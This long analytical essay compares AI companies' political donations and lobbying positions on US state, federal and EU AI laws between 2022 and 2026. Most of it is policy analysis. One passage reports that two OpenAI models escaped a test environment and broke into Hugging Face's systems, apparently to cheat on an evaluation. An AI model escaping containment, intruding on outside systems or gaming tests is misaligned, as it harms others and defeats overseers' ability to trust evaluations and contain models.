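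Leading the Future's donors may have paid less than the $125 million. Koltai reports that the main super PAC had disbursed about $52 million by early November. If it had received the full $125 million, about $73 million would have remained, but Bot Mutiny reports only $34 million in cash across the whole network in late October. Some of the money may have been pledged but not yet paid, or may have gone to groups that report elsewhere. This matters when testing whether donors made a financial sacrifice, because a pledge costs them nothing until they pay it.

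### Anthropic's gifts and their conditions

Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on February 12, 2026, and another $20 million in July. Its February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) lists the policies it wanted to promote: transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips, regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a federal framework. Anthropic also opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. A year earlier, its comments on the AI Action Plan had made no request about preemption. Opposing preemption is better evidence of belief than making no request, because it goes against the company's financial interest in a single set of rules.

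News organizations reported Anthropic's February gift to a nonprofit as money for election advertisements, and Anthropic corrected them in April. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the gift to influence federal elections, and disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic's July statement (2026) describes a broader restriction, under which the money, now $40 million in total, may not be used to help or hurt a candidate in any federal, state or local election.

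The condition could be a matter of principle or a way to comply with the contractor law. That law covers only federal elections, so the July wording goes further than it requires. Transformer argues that Public First looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future because people mistakenly assumed that Anthropic was funding its campaigns, and that this may have drawn in other donors and reassured nervous politicians.

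The money can also help in elections even if none of it is spent on advertisements. A social welfare nonprofit may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under half. Without Anthropic's money, those donors would have to pay for the educational work as well.

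Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic's donations in its total of more than $180 million and describes all of the money as an open effort to elect friendly candidates. That description is too simple given the conditions on Anthropic's gifts, but the half-and-half rule makes it partly right.

### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier developers. When he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, Leading the Future made him its main target. By February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

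By the June primary the sums were many times larger. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, a slightly higher total than Sledge's. By Stan's figures, the side that wanted regulation outspent the side that did not by almost two to one, although Transformer had warned in April that Public First might prove a "paper tiger".

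Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, and both networks got a poor return on their spending. Leading the Future had kept its target out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had at least "served to elevate the issue of AI".

Most of the money behind Bores came from donors the public cannot identify. Public First Action had passed $15.4 million to its Democratic arm by the time Koltai checked the filings, and under the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of it could be Anthropic's money. The nonprofit does not publish its other donors. They could be philanthropists with nothing to gain from AI policy or shareholders in an AI company, and nobody can test their motives without knowing which.

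### After the primaries

Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against Leading the Future (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July it launched a $15 million campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). That money would go toward changing opinion, whereas the money spent on Bores had gone toward the race for one seat.

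Leading the Future pulled back in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million, only 31 percent of it in competitive races, and that share would have been lower without its support for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before. Sledge calculates that 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

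The most likely reason is that support from the AI industry had become a liability. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, paid for the poll, and respondents had to imagine knowing who paid for an advertisement, which few voters know. But voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win.

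Graham lost after Leading the Future's arms had spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and that most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Democrats took both chambers that year, so AI alone cannot explain those losses. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left, according to counts published two days after the vote. Committees had until December 3 to file their full post-election reports, so the final totals may differ slightly.

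Leading the Future's shift toward safe seats is modest evidence that material interest drove its spending. A donor who hopes to change the membership of Congress should spend on close races, while one who hopes for allies in the next Congress can spend on candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls the second approach a "back the winners" strategy and shows that it makes a donor's record look better. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The strategy suits an industry that wants access, but it would also suit a sincere believer in light regulation who had run out of popular candidates to support.

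### Rivals on opposite sides

People from OpenAI and Anthropic paid for opposite sides of Bores's primary, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI companies share an interest in weak regulation and spend together to get it. Anthropic also put $40 million behind its requests for regulation, so in that sense at least they were more than talk.

Each firm's own interests could still explain its spending. Announcing a large gift to a safety group is good publicity for Anthropic, and some critics think the gift is really meant to burden rivals with strict rules. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many young companies that would have to follow dozens of state laws, so it has reason to fund efforts to create a single national rulebook, whatever its partners believe about government.

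Anthropic denies the charge. In its February announcement, the company says that the policies are not for its own benefit, that they would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The denial is weak evidence by itself, but a rule that exempts start-ups cannot work as an entry barrier against them. The rules could still give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI, Google and other large developers, though these companies can all afford to comply.

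In its July statement, Anthropic goes beyond rules it already meets by calling for independent evaluation of models, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Few companies would be subject to that last power more often than Anthropic. If it had wanted only to appear responsible, it could have stopped at transparency, which California law already required. It also calls for tighter export controls and action against foreign competitors that copy American models, both of which would protect its business. The safety requests are therefore better evidence of belief than the requests about China.

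Anthropic's two gifts, $40 million in total, were small relative to its revenue. The company reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so the gifts came to less than half a day's sales. A firm could spend that much out of conviction or for marketing with little effect on its shareholders.

### Personal gifts and company gifts

OpenAI said on June 1 that it has given nothing to super PACs or campaigns, according to *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026). In a separate statement on political advocacy, OpenAI says that the Brockmans support Leading the Future personally, that the company does not direct the network, and that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

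On paper, OpenAI gave nothing, while its president and his wife gave $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million, and its chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. Unlike the company's money, Amodei's gift can pay for campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

A personal gift should be better evidence of belief than a corporate one, because the giver spends their own money and answers to no shareholders. This evidence is weaker when most of the giver's wealth is in the company. If lighter rules raised the value of OpenAI, its president would gain along with other shareholders, and a gift in his own name would spare the company the controversy. The law may also have affected whether companies or individuals gave. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells to the federal government, so the ban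 on contributions by federal contractors would discourage it from giving to a super PAC whatever its leaders wanted.

*OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) contrasts two of Brockman's public acts in 2026. He signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf, which commits companies to work with "independent auditors", while the network he funds opposes rules that "unduly constrain" AI development. These acts are consistent if Brockman thinks that companies should accept audits by choice and that legislators would write bad laws. They would also make sense if he were offering a voluntary promise to make a binding law seem unnecessary. Support for a binding audit requirement would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the agreement doesn't contain one.

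The gifts of OpenAI's employees are much smaller but more revealing. Inc. (2026) reports that staff donated to the side that Brockman, the company's president, opposes, and that in May employees questioned its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about its relationship with Leading the Future. Sneha Revanur, who founded the policy group Encode, told Inc. that people who build the technology and know its risks best were worried. These employees work for the same company as Brockman, and many presumably own its shares, so beliefs about AI explain their gifts to the other side better than material interests do.

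Their gifts were too small to have much effect on any law, however, so the donors could express a view without expecting to lose money by it, much as founders could when they said in a survey that they would accept higher taxes. Employees at Anthropic have a similar outlet in AnthroPAC, a committee the company set up in April to collect voluntary contributions from staff and give them to candidates of both parties. Federal law caps each person's contribution at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Because the company created the committee and the money supports its allies in Congress, a contribution to AnthroPAC reveals much less about an employee's own beliefs than a gift that goes against the boss.

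## How rival companies lined up on the same laws

Unlike federal lobbying reports, companies' letters about particular bills show which side they took. When several rivals write about the same bill, differences in the rule cannot explain why they disagree, so these letters are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the debate over AI regulation. The comparison is still rough, because the companies differ in what they sell as well as in what their leaders believe, and lawmakers kept changing the bills while the companies were writing.

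### OpenAI and Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2022 European lawmakers considered applying the same label to general-purpose models, which customers can use for almost anything. Developers would have faced strict rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight however customers used the models.

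OpenAI argued against this in private, according to documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Three employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses like drafting job descriptions and exam questions. Microsoft and Google had likewise argued that the duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky use.

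The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI most of what it wanted. It dropped the amendment and gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Meanwhile, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and was touring world capitals to call for global regulation. In London he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark.

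The private requests and the public appeals are less contradictory than they look. Altman wanted licenses for the most powerful models, and a person who fears those models has no particular reason to want strict rules for software that drafts exam questions. OpenAI also sent its white paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now pointed to a harder problem, which is that OpenAI described its safety measures at length, then resisted when lawmakers proposed making such measures a legal minimum. A company that thought the measures necessary should have wanted its competitors to adopt them too. A Commission official also told TIME that OpenAI did not say at the June meeting what good regulation would look like. These details fit an interest in avoiding costs somewhat better than they fit a belief in regulation.

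Large companies kept lobbying, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (November 2023) accused them of trying to leave advanced models unregulated. The final Act nevertheless requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

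### Open and closed models

By then the industry had also divided over whether to release "open" models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, or to keep models closed and sell access to them. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open development, with members including Dell, Sony and the chip makers AMD and Intel. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, O'Brien (2023) described the dispute as being about both safety and who would profit from AI.

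A rule that holds developers responsible for how others use their models burdens open developers much more than closed ones. OpenAI can watch how customers use ChatGPT and cut off an abuser, but Meta cannot recall a model that strangers have already copied. Meta earns its money from advertising and can afford to give models away, IBM sells services to businesses that build on open models, and chip makers benefit when many companies run their own. Meta, IBM and the chip makers therefore have a material interest in opposing such a rule, while developers of closed models could gain from one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged commercial incentives against open source, though he also feared that future models would be too dangerous to release.

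Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favor their own models. He said doomsday warnings were helping people who wanted to ban open research. Chris Padilla of IBM called the warnings a "classic regulatory capture approach". If LeCun and Padilla were right, all three developers should have welcomed the next serious safety bill.

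### California's SB 1047

That bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described its duties as they stood in June:

- Before training, the developer had to write a safety plan and make sure that it could shut the model down.
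- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and from 2028 it needed a certificate from an outside auditor.
- A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation, or $10 million for a $100 million model, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

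The committee thought these duties "not onerous" and close to what developers already claimed to do. But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Microsoft also sent a lengthy letter against it. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta's Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". In response to one such worry, the committee had said that developers would only need to shut down copies they controlled. That left open who would pay if someone misused a downloaded copy.

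Start-ups and their investors opposed the bill, although few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, warned that it would stifle innovation. More than 130 founders joined the start-up investor Y Combinator in a letter saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". They also claimed that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that the criminal penalty was for developers who committed perjury by lying to the state about their tests. The investors' real stake was indirect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many start-ups build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, so they would suffer if Meta stopped releasing its open models.

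Organizations with less money at stake shared the concern about open models. Mozilla (2024), which is owned by a nonprofit foundation, wrote to Wiener with the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They described potential benefits of the bill as well as risks. The AI Alliance asked for a veto. The argument for openness is therefore more than a cover for Meta's business interests, though those interests are enough to explain why Meta makes it.

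### Two letters on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, and they took different sides.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle the national security questions frontier models raise. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He listed three bills in Congress that the company supported. He described one as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research resources and one as funding AI education, so none would have imposed duties on OpenAI. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

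Anthropic had started out closer to OpenAI's position. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to impose liability after harm occurred instead of judging safety plans beforehand. It also asked lawmakers to abolish the Frontier Model Division, extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and narrow the protections for whistleblowers. Lawmakers accepted many of these changes and rejected others. On August 21, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) still objected to parts of the auditing and enforcement rules, and described the burden as feasible for "companies like ours".

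The two companies agreed that the federal government was in principle the better place to regulate risks to national security. But Amodei wrote that he did not expect Congress to act in time, and he thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. He was right about Congress, which more than two years later has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. OpenAI's leaders may sincerely have expected Congress to act. However, a preference for federal rules places no burden on a company while no such rules exist, and OpenAI did not say in its letter what a state should do if Congress failed to act.

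Musk supported the bill, even though his company xAI was training large models. He called it a "tough call" and cited the risk to the public, according to Fortune (2024), which also listed Andreessen among the opponents. A law that added costs and liability for xAI went against Musk's direct material interest. But he was suing OpenAI at the time and might not have minded a law that burdened OpenAI more than xAI.

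Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could create a "false sense of security," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Start-ups, by contrast, had complained that the bill would burden them.

### SB 53, a law close to existing practice

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Developers choose what goes into their plans. They must also report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers responded to opponents by dropping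 mandatory audits, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so the maximum penalty equals about 16 minutes of its revenue.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, when it wanted companies to write their own plans and the state to enforce honesty about them. Anthropic also asked for the 15-day deadline and the removal of contractors. However, it proposed that a developer with an inadequate plan share liability for a catastrophe, and SB 53 has no such rule. The similarity does not establish that Anthropic wrote the law, since an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto also recommended a focus on disclosure.

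Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED (2025). Anthropic said the rules would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener likewise described the bill as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

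OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In a public letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more. Lehane argued correctly that federal agencies can run tests a state cannot, including tests that need access to sensitive information, but under SB 53 the state would collect reports, not test models.

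### New York, Brussels and the Senate

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most expensive models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies fought the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a less strict version that was close to SB 53 and had maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version. Praising a law that had already been signed carried little risk for them, and both had reason to prefer a New York law that matched California's.

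The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and companies that sign it get a simpler way to prove that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

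Meta's open models are a less convincing explanation for its refusal to sign the code because IBM and the French developer Mistral, which also release open models, both signed. Meta had other reasons to resist, including a long series of disputes with European regulators over privacy and competition, and its leaders had been saying for years that Europe regulates too much. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, so refusing brought it no exemption and may have made compliance harder to prove. The refusal is one of the few positions that Meta's professed beliefs explain better than its immediate business interests do.

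Anthropic and most of its rivals disagreed over the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged senators to pass it. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times in June, arguing that ten years was too long for a technology changing so fast, and asked Congress to set a federal disclosure standard instead. Supporting the moratorium, or staying silent while others lobbied, would have cost Anthropic less.

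### Preemption and new state rules in 2026

The argument about overriding state laws continued with the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Besides its three-year limit on state laws, it would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

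Companies with very different businesses supported preemption. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to preempt state rules. The hosts included Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Dell and Samsung mostly sell hardware and have no frontier model for a state to regulate, but they sell more hardware if their customers build AI faster. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said it opposed preemption unless Congress first enacted stronger safeguards.

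In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that regulation of frontier models belonged to the federal government. In July 2026 OpenAI's Lehane (2026) praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He proposed "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He named three essential elements: published safety plans with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits, which only the Illinois law required. He also welcomed the Obernolte-Trahan draft and warned states not to add much beyond those elements. Once three large states had passed similar laws, the cheapest outcome for a national company was for other states to copy them exactly, which Lehane's strategy would achieve. His support for audits goes further than that interest requires, because the California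 and New York laws did not include them.

In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find information to help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had since built new safeguards at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

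The incident gave OpenAI the new evidence of danger that an explanation based on beliefs requires. It also changed the company's interests, because OpenAI had already paid for the safeguards and a law would make its competitors pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the rules could become a "moat" around established companies if they later applied to smaller ones, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. At its current threshold, the law would mainly affect large rivals. OpenAI's request also helped it look responsible after an embarrassing failure, so this is a poor case for separating the two explanations.

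That month OpenAI (2026) also told Newsom that it strongly supported another state bill, SB 1119, on the safety of children who use companion chatbots. The company noted that the bill built on measures it had long promoted, so it probably gave up little by supporting it.

### Predictions and positions compared

The table compares each company's position with what each explanation would have predicted. If material interests explain the positions, a company should oppose new duties and liability unless they would hurt its competitors enough to make up for the burden, and it should support anything that leaves it with fewer sets of rules. Reputation doesn't count as an interest here, because it could explain almost any position. If ideas explain the positions, a company's position should match what its leaders had said in public about AI risk, openness and government. Andreessen and NVCA represent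 the investors. The table omits the RAISE Act because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it only after the text was final.

| Company and business | Rule | Position | Interest predicts | Professed beliefs predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closed models) | EU "high-risk" label, 2022 | Against | Against | For |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Against | Against | For |
| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Against | Against | For |
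| OpenAI | EU code | Signed | Sign | Sign |
| OpenAI | Preemption, 2026 | For, with federal safety rules | For | For |
| OpenAI | Stronger SB 53, 2026 | For | For | For |
| Anthropic (closed models) | SB 1047 | Sought cuts, then leaned for | Against | For |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | For | Against | For |
| Anthropic | EU code | Signed | Sign | Sign |
| Anthropic | Moratorium, 2025 | Against | For | Against |
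| Anthropic | Preemption, 2026 | Against without stronger federal rules | For | Against |
| Google (closed models, cloud) | SB 1047 | Against | Against | Unclear |
| Google | EU code | Signed | Sign | Unclear |
| Google | Moratorium and preemption | For | For | Unclear |
| Meta (open models) | SB 1047 | Against | Against | Against |
| Meta | EU code | Declined | Unclear | Decline |
| Meta | Moratorium, 2025 | For | For | For |
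| Musk's xAI (own models) | SB 1047 | For | Against | For |
| Nvidia (chips) | Preemption, 2026 | For | For | For |
| Venture investors | SB 1047 | Against | Against | Against |

Beliefs and material interests predict opposite positions in 8 of the 20 rows. Beliefs were the better predictor in four of those rows and interests in three. The eighth, Anthropic's position on SB 1047, partly fits both explanations, because the company bargained to reduce its exposure and then leaned toward a bill that would still have cost it something.

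The rows are nearly tied overall, but they split by company. OpenAI accounts for all three rows that favor interests, while Anthropic and Musk account for all four that favor beliefs. A single answer for the whole industry would therefore be misleading. In the rows for Nvidia, the investors and Meta's positions on American laws, beliefs and interests point the same way, so evidence about those positions cannot show which one explains them.

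A few judgments could change the score. Altman's public concern was about models much more capable than GPT-3, so the "high-risk" row might not be a fair test of his beliefs. Google's beliefs are unclear because executives at its DeepMind laboratory have warned of extinction, but the parent company has not adopted their view. If their warnings counted as Google's own beliefs, its opposition to SB 1047 and support for the moratorium would add two rows to the interest side, making the score five to four. Anthropic's rows on the moratorium and on preemption concern nearly the same issue, so they are hardly independent. Anthropic's support for SB 53 also counts for less than a full point because the law required little of it.

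### The charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Clark described his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also wrote that the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

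Amodei answered a week later. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard and agreed with the administration on many other issues.

The claim that Anthropic caused the state laws is weak. Advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both of Wiener's bills. Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 in its original form and endorsed SB 53 only five days before the 2025 session ended. Moreover, most state AI laws deal with other matters, such as deepfakes and hiring.

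The claim about start-ups does not fit the laws Anthropic supported, which put few duties on small companies. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 would have narrowed that bill too. It asked that the state be allowed to raise the threshold for coverage but not lower it. It also asked for a more predictable threshold for companies that adapt someone else's model, which it said would limit the bill's duties to larger companies. And it asked lawmakers to drop the new agency from the bill, which a company planning to capture a regulator would have little reason to request.

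One of Anthropic's requests did favor established companies. SB 1047 would have required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating among customers, which would have helped small buyers. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove the clause, arguing that it was unrelated to catastrophic risk. This was true, but Anthropic also depended on special arrangements with Amazon and Google, which had invested in it and supplied its computing power.

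Sacks's charge would be stronger if it were about large rivals. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei pointed out that some companies had not adopted safety plans and that others were vague about theirs. A disclosure law makes such companies catch up with Anthropic. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. A sincere company would therefore have a reason to want a law, because it could keep its own program without losing ground, but so would a self-interested one. However, the law costs rivals so little that imposing this cost on them would hardly be worth a campaign.

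The exemption for start-ups that Amodei cites shows that the law does not shut them out, but it does not show whether Anthropic gave anything up. Anthropic gave up very little on SB 53, because it already published its safety policy and detailed reports on its models. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law did add confidential summaries to the state about models in internal use, deadlines for reporting incidents, and penalties. It also prevented Anthropic from quietly abandoning its policy, which could matter if the policy ever became expensive to follow.

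SB 1047 would have cost Anthropic more. The company had proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if weaknesses in its safety plan contributed, even when someone else misused the model. Damages from a mass-casualty event could ruin a company. But Anthropic offered this in exchange for ending most enforcement before any harm occurred, and that enforcement would have been a more immediate burden. It may also have expected its own safety plan to compare well with its rivals' plans in court.

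In 2023 LeCun had also accused OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic, of using fear to capture regulation. A year later OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, so either their warnings were not a bid for regulation or the bill was not the kind of regulation they wanted. Sacks, a venture investor, has interests too, and investors in start-ups had opposed SB 1047 almost unanimously. His dislike of state AI laws suits such investors and also matches his stated views about government, so his position is as hard to explain as those of Meta and Nvidia.

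## Executives who changed their public position

It is hard to isolate the effect of leaders' beliefs by comparing rival companies, because the companies always differ in other ways too. Following one executive for several years partly solves this problem. People's temperament and values rarely change much in middle age, so when an executive's position changes, something else has probably changed first.

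To find out why an executive changed position, researchers can date the change as closely as the record allows, then check whether the executive's beliefs about AI, the company's finances, or the political situation changed shortly before it. Each cause should affect a different group of people. New evidence about AI should also change the views of people who have no company to protect. A change in one company's finances should change the positions of its own leaders but not those of its rivals. A change of government should move many executives toward the new government's views within a few months.

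To count as a reversal, an executive's earlier and later statements must also concern the same rule. An executive who calls for licensing the most powerful models and later opposes licensing ordinary software has not changed position. Because executives who change position attract more attention than those who don't, the comparison should include people with a reputation for consistency, such as Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei.

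### Sam Altman and the federal license

Altman has been on both sides of the question of whether developers should need the government's permission.

| Date | Position of Altman or OpenAI on federal rules | What had changed shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Governments should regulate superhuman AI | Nothing obvious; he had no AI company |
| May 2023 | A licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits | ChatGPT's success; a White House that wanted oversight |
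| May 2024 | Still an agency, but no detailed statutes | SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature |
| May 2025 | Approval before release would be "disastrous" | Trump's return; a $500 billion data-center plan |
| June 2026 | More money for federal testing, no approval | Trump's order on voluntary review |
| September 2026 | Mandatory safety rules and a slower pace | Models that escaped tests; approaching midterms |

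Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he published *Machine intelligence, part 2* in March 2015. He wrote that governments "should regulate the development of SMI", meaning superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted developers to show regulators from time to time what their systems could do, and suggested that past a certain point the work might continue only on computers cut off from any network. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He singled out Amodei among the people he thanked for reading drafts. Altman co-founded OpenAI nine months later, and he might well have expected to be among the developers whom such regulation would help.

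On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects, and he said that he owned no shares in OpenAI. He risked little by asking for regulation, because OpenAI led the field and could have met licensing conditions more easily than a newcomer, and both the subcommittee and the Biden White House wanted oversight. He would have said much the same whether he sincerely believed in regulation or was acting out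 of self-interest.

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman still wanted a regulatory agency rather than detailed statutes, which he thought would be out of date within twelve months. He also worried about overreach. That August, eleven weeks before the presidential election, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a concrete safety bill.

Altman broke with his earlier position at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, where he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Asked about a more modest proposal, to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He did favor "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

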